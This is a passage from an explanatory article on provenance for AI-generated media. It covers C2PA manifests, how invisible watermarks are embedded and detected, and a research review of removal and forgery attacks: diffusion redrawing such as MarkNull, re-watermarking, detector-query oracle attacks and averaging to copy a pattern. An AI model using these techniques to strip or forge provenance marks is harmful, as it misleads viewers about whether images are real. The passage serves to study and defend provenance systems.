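Young and colleagues recommend showing a thumbnail of the original and marking the region that the tool changed. In the protest picture, this would show that only the sky was edited. They also want platforms to preserve these details so that users can inspect them elsewhere. This is probably the most useful defence for a viewer who looks beyond the label, but it does not prove that the original was a photograph, since the AI tool may have no record of how the file it received was made. A signed original from the photojournalist's camera would be much better evidence.

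The attacker could also leave the photograph alone and generate a similar picture. When a checker correctly identifies the copy as synthetic, the attacker could cite that result as evidence that the original is synthetic too. Young and colleagues describe this attack on AI detectors, which look for signs of synthetic content without relying on a deliberate mark. A credential or watermark on the copy could also serve the attacker's purpose.

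Young and colleagues suggest that photographers could defend against such claims by storing their manifests in a shared system, where others could recover the original record with its date. No such system is in general use, and it would help only if the photographer had signed the picture and registered its manifest.

Accurate AI labels can also mislead when there is no attacker. Young and colleagues note that some photo applications apply AI touch-ups automatically, so the photographer may not know the software used AI. As this becomes more common, a label that reports only that some AI was used will be less useful for judging whether the scene was real.

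### Flaws that C2PA can repair and limits that remain

Existing cryptography can repair most of the faults that Golaszewski and colleagues found. Validators can check for revocation, and C2PA can bind timestamps to the signed data and write stricter rules for malformed files. The GPS problem can also be solved technically, although C2PA would have to still let people remove sensitive information. Nikon can fix its multiple exposure mode. These repairs require agreement among many companies, which may be harder than the engineering.

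Revocation checks would still leave a delay between a compromise and its discovery. If every validator had checked for revocation in September 2025, all of them would have rejected Horshack's AI picture once Nikon invalidated the certificates. Before then, even the strictest would have accepted it. Horshack reported the flaw publicly, but an attacker with a similar method would have good reason to keep it secret.

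Other limits would apply to any system that attaches signed records to files. Anyone who controls a copy of a file can delete its record, and a camera cannot establish that a scene is what a later caption says it is. A signer can also make true statements that give viewers a false impression. Better displays can reduce that risk, but how well they work depends on what viewers notice and understand, which a validator cannot check.

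## How robust watermarks work

Unlike a manifest, which anyone can delete without changing the picture, a robust watermark is part of the picture. Suppose someone asks an AI service for an image of a flooded street. Before the service delivers it, an encoder changes the pixels slightly. The user crops the image and sends it through a messaging app, which compresses it. A newsroom that receives the copy runs a decoder on it, without the original. The decoder returns a score for how strongly the image appears to be marked. Often it also returns a payload, a short string of bits that the encoder hid in the image, such as an identifier for the generator.

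This encoder works on finished images, so it can mark photographs and the output of any generator. Industry largely favours this approach over building the watermark into the generator, according to *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026).

### A signal too faint to see

*Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta whose encoder computes *y* = *x* + α*w*, where *x* is the original image, *y* is the marked image, *w* is a pattern that depends on both the image and the payload, and α sets the pattern's strength. The encoder shrinks the image to 256 by 256 pixels, computes the pattern, and enlarges the pattern to the image's original size. It then weakens the pattern where people would notice it, such as in a plain sky, and leaves it stronger along edges.

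Spread-spectrum watermarking, an older technique, is a simpler example of how software can find a pattern that people can't see. In its simplest form, a secret key assigns +1 or −1 at random to each pixel, and the encoder brightens the +1 pixels by α and darkens the −1 pixels by α. The decoder subtracts the average brightness, multiplies each pixel by its +1 or −1, and adds up the results. Across *N* pixels, the watermark contributes α*N* to the total. The image content is unrelated to the key, so it mostly cancels out and contributes a random amount of around σ√*N*, where σ is the standard deviation of the brightness. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about α√*N*/σ. For a 512 by 512 image with σ = 50 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, changing each pixel by one level gives a ratio of about 10.

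This works only if the decoder lines up the key with the right pixels. If someone crops a few rows from the top, the decoder matches every pixel with the wrong part of the key and the total falls to the level of chance. Gesny and Giboulot describe this as a longstanding problem for hand-designed schemes. A designer can make a signal withstand rotation, scaling and shifting, for example, but it then loses robustness to cropping. Neural networks have partly overcome the problem, because developers can train them on all these changes at once.

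### Training on damaged images

Developers usually train the encoder and decoder together. In Pixel Seal, the encoder hides a random message in a training image, and software then alters the result by cropping, rotating, brightening or compressing it. The decoder predicts the message from the altered copy, and a third network classifies images as marked or original. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce errors in the predicted message, and also adjusts the encoder so that the third network classifies marked images as originals. Because the decoder receives only altered copies, the encoder has to learn patterns that survive the alterations.

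*The Stable Signature* (2023) measures how much the simulated edits contribute. It compares two decoders for 16-bit messages, one trained with the edits and one without, by the share of bits each reads correctly.

| Edit before decoding | Trained without simulated edits | Trained with them |
|---|---|---|
| Crop to 10% of the area | 100% | 100% |
| Double the brightness | 99% | 99% |
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 56% | 99% |
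| Shrink to 70% of the area | 48% | 91% |
| Compress as JPEG at quality 50 | 50% | 90% |

Without the training, the decoder got only half the bits right after compression or a modest change of size. Guessing would do as well, so the message was completely lost. Cropping and brightness changes did no harm with or without the training.

Training protects a watermark mainly against the kinds of edit that developers simulated. Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, warn that other edits may substantially reduce accuracy. They also found that training a decoder against compression while holding the encoder fixed made its readings worse. A decoder cannot learn to read a signal that compression has erased, so developers usually have to train the encoder too. Other developers have had better results by training both networks together and then training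 the decoder alone.

### Quality, robustness and payload

The simplest way to make a watermark more robust is to increase α, but a large enough α makes the watermark visible. Compression makes this trade-off hard to avoid because, as Bistroń and Piotrowski explain, it discards the faint, fine detail where an encoder can most easily hide a signal.

A larger payload leaves less signal for each bit. In the spread-spectrum example, the whole image carried one bit. If the encoder instead divides the pixels among 100 bits, the signal-to-noise factor for each bit falls from about 10 to about 1. The decoder would then misread roughly 15% of the bits even in an undamaged image. Restoring the original factor would require changing each pixel by ten times as much.

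Neural networks use the image more efficiently, but the same conflict remains. *MetaSeal* (2025) reports that HiDDeN, an influential early system, read 98.7% of bits correctly with a 32-bit message and about 50% with a 512-bit one. Later systems do much better. ChunkySeal, for example, holds 1,024 bits, though Bistroń and Piotrowski note that its encoder is roughly ninety times larger than that of its 256-bit predecessor. Part of the limit may come from poor design. Gesny and Giboulot found that current decoders leave much of their internal capacity unused, and they raised the maximum from 256 bits to 656 by redesigning the system around the same network architecture.

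A few misread bits are enough to spoil an identifier. If errors in different bits are independent, a decoder that reads each of 256 bits correctly 99.7% of the time will get the complete message wrong more than half the time. Developers therefore add an error-correcting code, which uses some of the hidden bits as redundancy so that software can repair errors in the others. This makes the usable payload smaller than the number of hidden bits.

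People have to judge visual quality, because automatic measures can miss obvious flaws. In tests by Souček and colleagues, Video Seal 0.0, an early Meta system, scored best on a standard measure of average pixel difference, yet it left small but very visible blemishes. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of human test used at Google DeepMind. Team members compared marked and unmarked versions side by side, and the target was for them to do little better than guessing. Outside raters looked for flaws in one version at a time, which is closer to what an ordinary viewer would experience.

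Logos, sparse drawings and nearly uniform images are particularly hard to watermark because they have few places to hide a pattern. Gowal and colleagues say a service can choose not to mark such images, which allows a better compromise for the rest. An image might then have no watermark even though it came from a service that marks nearly everything.

Video watermarks must also survive harsher compression. After cropping, a brightness change and compression combined, Pixel Seal read 91% of bits correctly in AI-generated images but only 70% in AI-generated video. Its encoder saves time on video by sharing part of its calculation across four neighbouring frames. Audio encoders change the sound wave slightly. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) compared openly available systems and found that Meta's AudioSeal gave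 the best balance for audio. AudioSeal's training uses auditory masking, the tendency of louder sounds to hide quieter ones, and its detector can show which parts of a recording are marked.

### Watermarks made during generation

A diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. A developer can hide a watermark in that starting noise. The method in *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) places a ring pattern in the noise's frequencies. To check an image, software runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings. *Gaussian Shading* (2024) instead hides a string of bits by using them to control which noise values are positive and which are negative. The values still follow the same bell curve as ordinary noise, so the method need not reduce image quality.

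Gowal and colleagues accept that such methods can be lossless, while any encoder that works on finished images causes some loss. They still chose a separate encoder because Google has many generators and wanted one system for all of them. A watermark in the starting noise is tied to a particular model, and checking for it means running that model backwards, which is slow. Google expects to check images several orders of magnitude more often than it generates them, so the time each check takes matters more. Recent methods such as those in *OSI* (2026) and *FARI* (2026) reduce that time by estimating the noise in a single step.

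Bistroń and Piotrowski cite tests in which all but one of the methods failed on rotated images. This is apparently because the backward process handles rotation poorly whatever the shape of the pattern, even if it is a ring, which looks the same when rotated.

*The Stable Signature* describes another way to mark images during generation, which is to retrain the last stage of a diffusion model so that every image it produces contains a fixed 48-bit code. The retraining took about a minute on one graphics processor. A conventional decoder can read the code without running the model backwards.

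Text watermarks are usually added during generation too. At each step a language model has several plausible next words, and a secret key marks some of them as favoured. The model chooses favoured words slightly more often than usual, and a detector counts them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of the words in ordinary text are favoured and 60% in marked text. A marked 400-word article would then contain about 240 favoured words instead of 200, which is four standard deviations above chance. A marked 25-word post would contain about 15 instead of 12.5, only one standard deviation above chance, which is too little evidence. Paraphrasing weakens the signal because it replaces the words that carry it. If someone without the key rewrites three quarters of the article, the expected count falls to 210, also one standard deviation above chance. A stronger preference for favoured words would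 make the watermark easier to detect but distort the writing more. Some distortion is unavoidable, because *SimpleMark* (2026) proves that a watermark cannot hold even one bit if the word probabilities stay exactly the same under every key.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

A decoder produces bits from any image, marked or not, so a checker needs a rule for deciding when the bits are evidence of a watermark. The standard approach is a hypothesis test. The checker assumes that the image is unmarked and rejects that assumption only if the result would be very unlikely for an unmarked image.

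Suppose a service hides the same known 100-bit code in every image, and the checker counts how many decoded bits match it. If unmarked images match each bit by chance, like independent tosses of a fair coin, they will average 50 matches with a standard deviation of 5. The probability of at least *t* matches is then

- P(matches ≥ *t*) = [C(100, *t*) + C(100, *t* + 1) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits from 100. For *t* = 73 the probability is 2.3 in a million, and for *t* = 74 it is 0.83 in a million. A threshold of 74 therefore keeps false positives below one in a million, and a marked image will still pass if damage has changed as many as 26 of its bits.

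Longer codes tolerate more damage. For the same false-positive limit, *TraceMark-LDM* (2025) sets the threshold at 30 matching bits out of 32, 41 out of 48 and 167 out of 256, so the required share falls from 94% to 65%.

The threshold must be higher if the checker compares each image with many codes, for example one per customer. With 1,000 codes and a threshold of 74, the chance that an unmarked image matches at least one rises to about 1 in 1,200. In *The Stable Signature*, going from one 48-bit code to 1,000 codes raised the threshold from 41 to 44.

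#### Why Google rejects the fair-coin assumption

These calculations are accurate only if the bits decoded from unmarked images behave like independent flips of a fair coin. A neural decoder responds to features of the image, so some bits may usually come out as 1, and some may tend to change together. *The Stable Signature* reports a bit that came out as 1 on 95% of unmarked images. After a correction step, the most biased bit was still 1 on 68% of images, compared with 52% in a simulation of fair coins.

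Dependence between bits can greatly increase the false positive rate. Suppose a decoder's 100 bits form 50 pairs, and the two bits in each pair either both match the code or both fail to. An unmarked image still matches 50 bits on average, but reaching 74 now requires only 37 of the 50 pairs to match, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,100. The checker would produce more than 500 times as many false positives as the formula predicts.

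Gowal and colleagues therefore reject the fair-coin assumption and calibrate SynthID-Image on held-out images, meaning images that they did not use in training. They run the decoder on *n* images known to be unmarked and record the scores. For a new image, they count how many of those scores are at least as high as the new one, and call that count *c*. The *p*-value is

- *p* = (1 + *c*) / (*n* + 1)

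If four of 9,999 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, *p* is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. If the checker reports a watermark only when *p* is at most 0.1%, the false-positive rate will be at most 0.1%, however the decoder's bits are distributed. Google can run a second test against images known to be marked, and the system can return no verdict when the score is plausible for both marked and unmarked images.

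With *n* unmarked calibration images, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), so a limit of one in a million needs at least 999,999 images. New images must also resemble the calibration set, because a threshold calibrated on photographs might not be reliable for line drawings. Google can update the set without retraining the decoder.

Other developers still use the formula. Souček and colleagues say that one advantage of a known code is that it gives a statistical bound without careful calibration. But the biased bits show that the bound can be wrong for a real decoder, so a developer who relies on it should at least check it on unmarked images. Watermarks in starting noise can have the same problem. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) found that Tree-Ring's *p*-values are unreliable for real photographs, because the noise that software recovers from them does not follow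 the assumed bell curve.

The rule for deciding whether an image is watermarked can matter as much as the decoder. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested Adobe's TrustMark with its own error-correcting detector, which accepts any valid message, so an unmarked image can pass by matching any one of many. The detector reported a watermark on 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. They recommend testing for the specific payload expected.

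### How SynthID-Image performed

SynthID-Image reports whether an image is watermarked separately from the watermark's payload, so a checker can detect the watermark without reading the whole payload. Each watermark also depends on the image that contains it, which is meant to make it harder to copy to another image. Google can update the decoder at any time but cannot change the watermarks in images already in circulation, so future decoders will have to recognise old versions of the watermark as well as new ones.

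In October 2025, Gowal and colleagues published results for SynthID-O, a variant that holds 136 bits and is available to Google's partners. They watermarked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and applied 30 everyday transformations, including colour changes, added noise, overlaid text, compression, rotation, cropping and combinations of edits. They tested each edit once at a random strength and once at its most severe setting. They set every system's detection threshold to give an average false-positive rate of 0.1% across the most severe edits.

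| System | Payload in bits | Detected, all edits at random strength | Detected, combinations at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 | 99.98% | 98.06% |
| WAM | 32 | 90.62% | 55.96% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 256 | 88.8–88.9% | 31.0–31.4% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 | 78.6–79.0% | 21.2–21.7% |
| VideoSeal 0.0 | 96 | 78.4–78.9% | 27.7–29.1% |
| StegaStamp | 100 | 72.4–72.6% | 27.1–27.8% |
| InvisMark | 100 | 70.1–70.4% | 6.8–7.9% |
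| TrustMark-P | 100 | 66.3–66.7% | 4.2–4.8% |

The ranges arise because several images can have the same score at the threshold. On unedited images, every system detected at least 99.9% of watermarks, so the differences come almost entirely from the edits. StegaStamp, for example, detected every watermark after added noise but only about 25% after spatial edits such as rotation and cropping.

In a separate test on 1,000 AI-generated images, with 10,000 ratings per system, SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws and StegaStamp added the most. A more visible watermark therefore does not explain SynthID-O's lead.

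The payload was less robust than the detection score. On the most severe combinations, SynthID-O read 89.46% of bits correctly, so about 14 of the 136 bits were wrong before any error correction. A checker might therefore know that an image is marked but be unable to tell which customer's service marked it. When the researchers counted matching payload bits instead of using the detection score, detection on those combinations fell from 98.06% to about 92%.

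Google chose the edits used to test its own product, and the choice of edits can change the ranking considerably. Microsoft's InvisMark came close to last in Google's test of combined edits, reading only 57% of bits correctly even when the edits were applied at random strengths. In Meta's tests, which combined a crop, a brightness change and JPEG compression, InvisMark read 94% to 98% correctly and was one of the two best systems. SynthID-O's lead in Google's test is large, but different edits might change the margin.

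The false-positive rate, 0.1%, is also much higher than in the 100-bit example. A checker that examined a million unmarked images would wrongly flag about 1,000. A service that checks many images would probably need a stricter threshold, which would make it miss more marked images.

Above all, the test measures how well the watermark survives ordinary handling. The researchers chose the edits and their strengths in advance and did not adjust them in response to the results. Someone trying to remove a watermark can adjust an edit that fails and try again, or have another AI model redraw the image. An attacker also needs only one edit that works, while the 99.98% figure is an average over 30 kinds. Gowal and colleagues trained SynthID-Image against some deliberate attacks, but they consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

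## How watermarks are removed and forged

The best-known theoretical work on watermark removal concludes that, under two assumptions, no watermark can withstand an attacker who keeps trying new edits.

### The impossibility argument

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark survives a specified set of changes, such as compression or cropping. A strong watermark survives any change an attacker with limited computing power can make without significantly reducing the content's quality. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under its two assumptions, even if the attacker doesn't know the secret key or which scheme the service uses.

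The proof assumes that the attacker will accept any unmarked output at least as good as the marked one. A student who gets a marked essay from an AI service, for example, can use any unmarked essay that would earn the same grade. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a quality function *Q*(*x*, *y*), which scores output *y* from 0 to 1 as a response to prompt *x*. The attacker starts with a marked output *y* and succeeds by finding an output *y*′ that the detector does not flag and for which *Q*(*x*, *y*′) ≥ *Q*(*x*, *y*).

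The first assumption is that the attacker can measure *Q*. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes, each with some minimum chance of preserving quality. A long series of quality-preserving changes must also be able to lead from any good output to any other, gradually losing all connection with the starting point. Mathematicians call this gradual loss mixing.

The attacker makes a random change to the watermarked output, keeps it if quality has not fallen, discards it otherwise, and repeats. This is a random walk through the set of good outputs. Once the walk has mixed, the current output is almost unrelated to the marked original, and therefore to the key, which the service chose at random. The detector then flags it about as often as any unmarked content, and a usable detector must rarely flag content unrelated to its key. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack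 would succeed about 99.9% of the time.

The number of steps the walk needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *g*), where *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 when the walk mixes slowly. This factor is 100 when *g* is 0.99 and a million when *g* is 0.999999. The theorem assumes that the walk mixes reasonably fast and does not establish the value of *g* for real essays or pictures.

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that checking work is usually no harder than producing it, so a model good enough to write the essay should be able to grade it. They expect better models to make the attacker's task easier. They defend the second by arguing that watermarking has a similar requirement, since the marked outputs must be a small subset of many good ones. If a prompt has exactly one good answer, the attacker has no other good answer to move to, but the service cannot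 watermark that answer either.

They also tried the attack on three text watermarks, and it reduced the average detection scores from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 standard deviations above chance to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7. All three final averages are below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-4 compared the altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to +1 and slightly preferred the originals, with average scores between −0.09 and −0.07. However, those averages cover only the texts on which the attack succeeded. They also report removing image watermarks, including Stable Signature, with minor loss of quality.

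### Testing the two assumptions

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on text in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, the most thorough reply. They ran random walks with seven kinds of change, from replacing single words to paraphrasing whole documents. To test mixing, they took two starting texts for the same prompt, altered one of them for up to 1,000 steps, and asked language models which of the two the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the models could have done no better than chance, but they identified the right source in all 4,555 tests, although 53 needed a second or third model.

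This is good evidence that the walks had not mixed, but not that the watermarks had survived. Mixing guarantees that the attack works, but an attack may also work without it, because a text can lose the statistical signal that a detector measures while still clearly resembling its original.

The first assumption was also poorly supported. Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human judgements of altered texts and tested automatic judges against them. The best judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, scored 77.4% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Over hundreds of steps, even occasional wrong approvals can make the text visibly worse.

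In complete attacks on three watermarks, the walks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time on average. Volunteers then reviewed a sample of the successes and judged about 60% of them worse than the originals, which reduced the estimated success rate to 10.5%. Both rates are averages over 21 combinations of watermark and kind of change, but a sensible attacker would use the best combination available. Changing one sentence at a time removed one of the watermarks in 74.7% of attempts, or an estimated 48.6% after human review. The reviews were small, with ten volunteers and at most 20 texts per combination.

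The study therefore shows that the generic attack was much less effective in 2025 than the theorem might suggest. This does not refute the theorem, and Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better automatic judges could make the attack viable. Language models have improved considerably since then, so the 77.4% figure probably understates what an attacker could achieve now.

A more lasting objection is that small edits may not lead from one good output to another without a loss of quality along the way. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a story prompt to which both *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would be excellent responses. Changing one into the other by small edits would probably produce muddled mixtures of the two, which the attacker's own quality check would reject. The simple version of the walk might therefore get stuck, though the attacker could allow temporary drops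 in quality or make larger changes.

*Disappearing Ink* (2025) objects to assuming a quality judge for computer programs, because deciding whether an altered program still does what the prompt asked is closely related to the halting problem, which no general procedure can solve. The objection is sound against a perfect judge, but an attacker may be satisfied with a program that passes some tests. The paper's main finding is that obfuscation, which rewrites code so that it works the same but is harder to read, breaks a common family of code watermarks.

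None of these replies tested pictures, for which the first assumption seems easier to satisfy. Someone who wants to pass off a synthetic picture of a flooded street can look at each altered version. But this attacker may be less flexible than the student with the essay, because an equally good picture of something else is useless if the picture has to show a particular street or politician.

### A provable guarantee with limits

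Zhang and colleagues do not rule out watermarks that resist attackers who can change the content only by a limited amount. Recent work has produced guarantees of such resistance for watermarks in a diffusion model's starting noise.

One such scheme sets the signs of the noise values, as Gaussian Shading does, using a code that looks random to anyone without the key, so nobody without it can feasibly tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. An attacker without the key may still be able to remove the mark. Because the detector reads signs, the attacker knows that the boundary for each value is zero and that a small change can flip values already close to it. For values that follow a bell curve, flipping the easiest 10% of signs takes a change about one fourteenth as large as the random noise that would flip the same share.

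Earlier researchers responded by mixing the values together with a secret rotation, so that an attacker no longer knows which direction leads to the boundary. They proved that an attacker who has access only to marked pictures can do no better than adding random noise. But Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, show that the protection fails if the attacker can also submit a batch of samples to the detector. The detector's answers reveal the rotation, and because the same rotation protects every picture, the attacker has to recover it only once.

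Their own scheme uses a new rotation for each picture and a long-term secret to hide the information needed to reconstruct that rotation. They prove that an efficient attacker who may make a change of size σ has at most a negligible advantage over someone who adds random noise of size √2σ, which has twice the power. They also prove that this result fails for any factor smaller than √2.

This is a real advance, but the guarantee is only a comparison with random noise. It does not establish how much noise the watermark survives, and it covers attackers who choose all their detector queries before they receive the picture they want to clean. The limit σ also applies to changes in the noise values, not to visible changes, so an attacker could redraw a picture to look much the same while exceeding σ by a wide margin. Lee and Chang report that their scheme withstood some redrawing attacks in tests,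 but the proof does not guarantee this. The scheme is a weak watermark in the terms of *Watermarks in the Sand*, though its specification is unusually precise.

### Attackers who have only the picture

The least equipped attacker has a watermarked picture and some image software, but no key, detector or knowledge of the scheme. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Editing Away the Evidence* why ordinary AI editing can erase a watermark even when the person editing isn't trying to remove it.

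A diffusion editor first adds noise to the picture and then uses its model to rebuild a clean one that follows the user's instruction. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 1, the noisy picture is

- √*a* × picture + √(1 − *a*) × noise

where *a* is between 0 and 1 and is smaller for stronger edits. In the spread-spectrum example from the previous section, where the signal-to-noise ratio was about 10, this step multiplies the ratio by √*a*. Even with *a* = 0.5 the ratio is still about 7, so a moderate amount of noise would not hide that watermark from its detector. The rebuilding step is more destructive. The model fills in fine detail typical of the images it was trained on, and a faint artificial pattern is not typical. Qi and colleagues argue that even an edit to one region can damage the signal elsewhere, because the model may rebuild pixels outside that region. All the tables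 in the paper use hypothetical values, so it explains the problem but does not measure it.

*MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tests an attack designed to remove watermarks. The attack uses a freely available image model to rebuild a marked picture, weakening statistical traces of its origin while limiting visible change. The researchers tested it on nine watermarks, with 100 images each. For the eight watermarks that carry a message, the table shows the share of hidden bits that decoders read correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

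| Watermark | Before the attack | After MarkNull |
|---|---|---|
| DwtDct | 100% | 55.1% |
| RivaGan | 100.0% | 59.8% |
| HiDDeN | 99.0% | 60.6% |
| Stable Signature | 99.8% | 49.1% |
| VINE | 99.8% | 64.9% |
| SleeperMark | 100.0% | 42.9% |
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | 41.6% |
| PRC | 100% | 51.2% |

The average after the attack is 53.1%, which Cao and colleagues describe as close to random guessing. That average makes the attack look somewhat more effective than it was, because results below 50% cancel out results above it. A result far below 50% means the signal is still there but inverted, so a defender could flip the bits back, as they point out in their discussion of video. The eight results are on average about 7 percentage points away from 50%, although their average is only about 3 points away. Even so, most detectors would probably fail. For a 100-bit code, the best result in the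 table corresponds to about 65 matching bits, well short of the 74 needed to keep false positives below one in a million.

The ninth watermark, Tree-Ring, carries no message. At a 1% false-positive rate, its detector still found 43 of the 100 marks after MarkNull, and some older attacks removed more. But MarkNull works fairly well on very different kinds of watermark and damages the picture less than earlier attacks do. It averaged 3.93 on the study's composite quality score, the highest of any attack, against 3.78 for the best earlier one. The score combines automatic measures, which can miss visible flaws.

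#### The test on SynthID

Cao and colleagues also report a 100% success rate against SynthID. They tested only 20 images, all made with Google's Imagen 3, and checked them by asking Gemini. With 20 successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 86% at the 95% confidence level. A larger test on images from Google's current generators could give a different figure, but it is unlikely to show that the attack rarely works.

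Like MarkNull, six of the seven older attacks removed the watermark from all 20 images, but with lower quality scores. The seventh, which compresses and rebuilds the picture with a small neural network called a variational autoencoder, removed it from none. This fits Gowal and colleagues' account that they specifically made Google's SynthID-Image robust against weak redrawing attacks, such as those using variational autoencoders. The defence seems to have worked against the kind of attack Google prepared for but not against more powerful redrawing.

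The attack reduced image quality somewhat. A milder version that still removed SynthID changed pixel values by a root-mean-square average of about 14 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, calculated from the published quality figures. A person comparing the altered picture closely with the original might notice the difference, but someone who sees only the altered picture on social media can't make that comparison.

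Video watermarks were not much more resistant. On short clips generated from 20 prompts, MarkNull reduced the share of bits recovered correctly from two video watermarks from 100% to 47% and 50%. The clips' scores on an automatic quality measure fell from 0.66 to 0.57 and from 0.62 to 0.55.

This kind of attack may leave traces. Cao and colleagues built a detector that rebuilds a picture with a diffusion model and measures how much it changes, since attacked pictures tend to change more. For one watermark it caught over 90% of attacked pictures with few false alarms, but for others the amounts of change in attacked and untouched pictures overlapped. The researchers compared attacked pictures only with unaltered watermarked ones. Filtered or retouched pictures might also change a lot, and the detector would then mistake ordinary editing for an attack.

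### Attackers who know the scheme

Knowing which scheme marked a picture makes the watermark easier to remove, even without the key. In "Erasing the Invisible", a 2024 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, attackers who knew the method removed watermarks more effectively than those who did not, according to *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026). *No free lunch in LLM watermarking* (Pang, 2024) reported that common design choices also leave text watermarks easy to remove.

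Bulychev and colleagues then found that a person with almost no skill can remove a watermark by adding a second one. Adding and removing a watermark both require finding a small, invisible change to the image that changes whether a detector responds, so a tool designed to add watermarks might also remove them. The researchers tested eight original watermarks against six added afterwards, on two collections of images, for a total of 96 combinations.

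For watermarks that an encoder adds to a finished picture, running the same encoder again with a different message usually did the most damage. It reduced detection of StegaStamp, Pixel Seal and Video Seal almost to zero at a 1% false-positive rate, plausibly because an encoder tends to put every message in the same kind of place, so the second overwrites the first. One of the six added watermarks also made Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, two watermarks made during generation, almost undetectable, but the other five had little effect on them. Re-watermarking reduced quality less than half as much as the strongest redrawing attacks in the comparison.

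For two of the eight watermarks, detection stayed at or above 50% whichever mark was added. Watermarks from different schemes can often coexist in one picture, and Bulychev and colleagues cite earlier work that treats this as a useful feature.

An attacker who doesn't know which watermarking scheme was used may be able to identify it from the image alone. The researchers trained a classifier that did this with 87.8% to 95.3% accuracy. When they used its predictions to choose the second watermark, the share of correctly read bits fell by 25% to 48%. Error-correcting codes in some of these schemes fail when more than 8% to 10% of bits are wrong.

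These results matter most for schemes whose encoders are public. SynthID was not among the eight, and Google does not let the public download its encoder. Adding a second SynthID mark also shouldn't hide that a picture is watermarked, because SynthID detects the presence of a watermark separately from its message. The second mark could still damage the message that identifies which service made the picture.

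### Attackers who can query a detector

People need a detector to check the pictures they come across, but an attacker can use its answers to learn when a watermark is gone, and so make the smallest change that removes it. An attacker without a detector has to guess, and may damage the picture more than necessary or stop too early.

Text experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest how much feedback from a detector helps an attacker. They recorded the detection score throughout each attack. An attacker without feedback, who had to accept the final version, succeeded 26.1% of the time. An attacker who could follow the score and stop at its lowest point would have succeeded 36.4% of the time. Both figures are from before the human review of quality. This is a modest use of a detector, because the feedback affected only when to stop, not which changes to make.

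A patient attacker can learn about the scheme itself, as Lee and Chang did when they recovered the secret rotation. They argue that limiting queries per account offers only partial protection. An attacker who can choose all the queries in advance can submit them from many accounts at the same time. An attack in which each query depends on the last answer is harder to divide among accounts. SynthID already has a public detector, and Google has announced an interface that would let software send the detector queries in batches. Lee and Chang expect such access to become normal for all kinds of watermarks, partly because of the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act.

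An attacker might instead build an imitation of the detector and query that, with no limits and no record of the queries. The imitation need not be perfect, because Gowal and colleagues warn that a change that fools one neural network often fools a similar one. Whether anyone has built such an imitation of SynthID's detector is disputed. Lee and Chang describe a popular open-source program as an approximation of it, but when a claim to have reverse-engineered SynthID circulated in April 2026, Google denied it. The program's popularity doesn't show how often it agrees with Google's detector, and Lee and Chang mention it as a reason to take such attacks seriously while aiming their own attack at a different scheme.

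Young and colleagues use the term "oracle attacks" for attempts to learn from a detector's answers. They advise companies not to open a watermark detector to the public without safeguards, such as several watermarks in each picture or different keys. For instance, if a public detector looked for only one of two watermarks, an attacker could use it to remove that one but would get no feedback about the other, which the company or a forensic investigator could still find. Members of the public would then sometimes get a wrong answer even though the company had the correct one.

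### Putting a mark on a real photograph

In forgery, the attacker tries to add a watermark rather than remove one. Suppose the official who wants to discredit the protest photograph can add an AI generator's watermark to it. A checker would then report that an AI tool had processed a picture that came straight from the photojournalist's phone.

Most watermarks can be forged by someone who has the detector, because the encoder and the detector depend on the same secret. In the spread-spectrum example, anyone who extracts the key from the detector can add the pattern to any photograph. A neural detector has no simple list of pixels to steal, but someone with a copy of it can adjust a real photograph slightly until the detector reports a watermark.

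An attacker may not need the detector to remove or forge a watermark. Suppose an encoder adds the same pattern, one brightness level strong, to every picture, and the brightness of each picture varies with a standard deviation of 50 levels. If the attacker averages 10,000 unrelated marked pictures, their contents largely cancel out, leaving random variation of about half a level, while the pattern remains one level strong. This gives the attacker a good estimate of the pattern, which can then be added to other pictures or subtracted from marked ones.

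#### Marks that depend on the picture

The usual defence against this kind of copying is to make the watermark depend on the picture. During training, Google penalised its encoder when a watermark taken from one image worked on another. If this succeeds, averaging many pictures reveals no common pattern, and the detector should not recognise a mark copied from a synthetic landscape onto the protest photograph. Gowal and colleagues add that a generator should return the same marked picture when someone repeats a request with the same prompt and random starting point. Otherwise, the person could compare two copies of the same image and see what the watermark had changed.

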